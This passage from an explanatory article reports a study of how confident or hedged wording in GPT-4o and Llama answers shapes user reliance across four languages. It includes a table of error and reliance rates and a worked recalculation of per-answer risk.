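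| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with strong phrases that were wrong, GPT-4o (%) | 11.3 | 16.0 | 15.4 | 14.9 |
| Answers with strong phrases that were wrong, Llama 3.1 70B (%) | 35.6 | 42.8 | 66.4 | 53.1 |
| Strong phrases that participants relied on (%) | 66.3 | 54.5 | 61.9 | 78.9 |
| Estimated risk of relying on a wrong answer, GPT-4o (%) | 7.5 | 8.7 | 9.5 | 11.7 |

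The same people relied more on a model in Japanese than in English at every level of certainty it expressed, even when it hedged. Japanese speakers routinely use expressions like "I think" and "maybe", so a reader may take them as ordinary politeness rather than a warning. GPT-4o also hedged often in Japanese, where 59% of its phrases were weak ones. If an assistant hedged about the envelope in Japanese, the hedge might therefore have little effect on the shopper.

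Rathi and colleagues conclude that the risk is about one and a half times as high in Japanese as in English. Their estimate covers only answers with a strong phrase and doesn't account for how often such phrases occur. GPT-4o used them in 42% of its English answers, 53% of its German ones and at most 41% of its Japanese ones. Multiplying the estimate for each language by these shares gives a risk per answer of 3.1% in English, 5.1% in German and no more than 4.8% in Japanese, so the risk may be highest in German. This calculation omits hedged answers, on which the Japanese readers also relied more. Both estimates also assume that people would rely on answers to exam questions as often as they did on geography trivia.

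Leaving out phrases that express confidence is no safer, because participants relied even more on plain statements such as "The answer is" than on phrases expressing strong confidence. Models also rarely express doubt unless the prompt asks for it.

The study shows that wording changes how much people rely on a model, but it can't show that any wording led to better decisions, because the participants never saw an answer that could be right or wrong. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, and using a more cautious phrase for every answer lowers reliance from 66% to 40%. The user then accepts about 5 fewer wrong answers, but also looks up about 21 more right ones. If the cautious phrase appeared only on the wrong answers, she would avoid the same 5 errors without looking up any more right answers. The models' phrases barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, so the first case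 is closer to what their users would experience.
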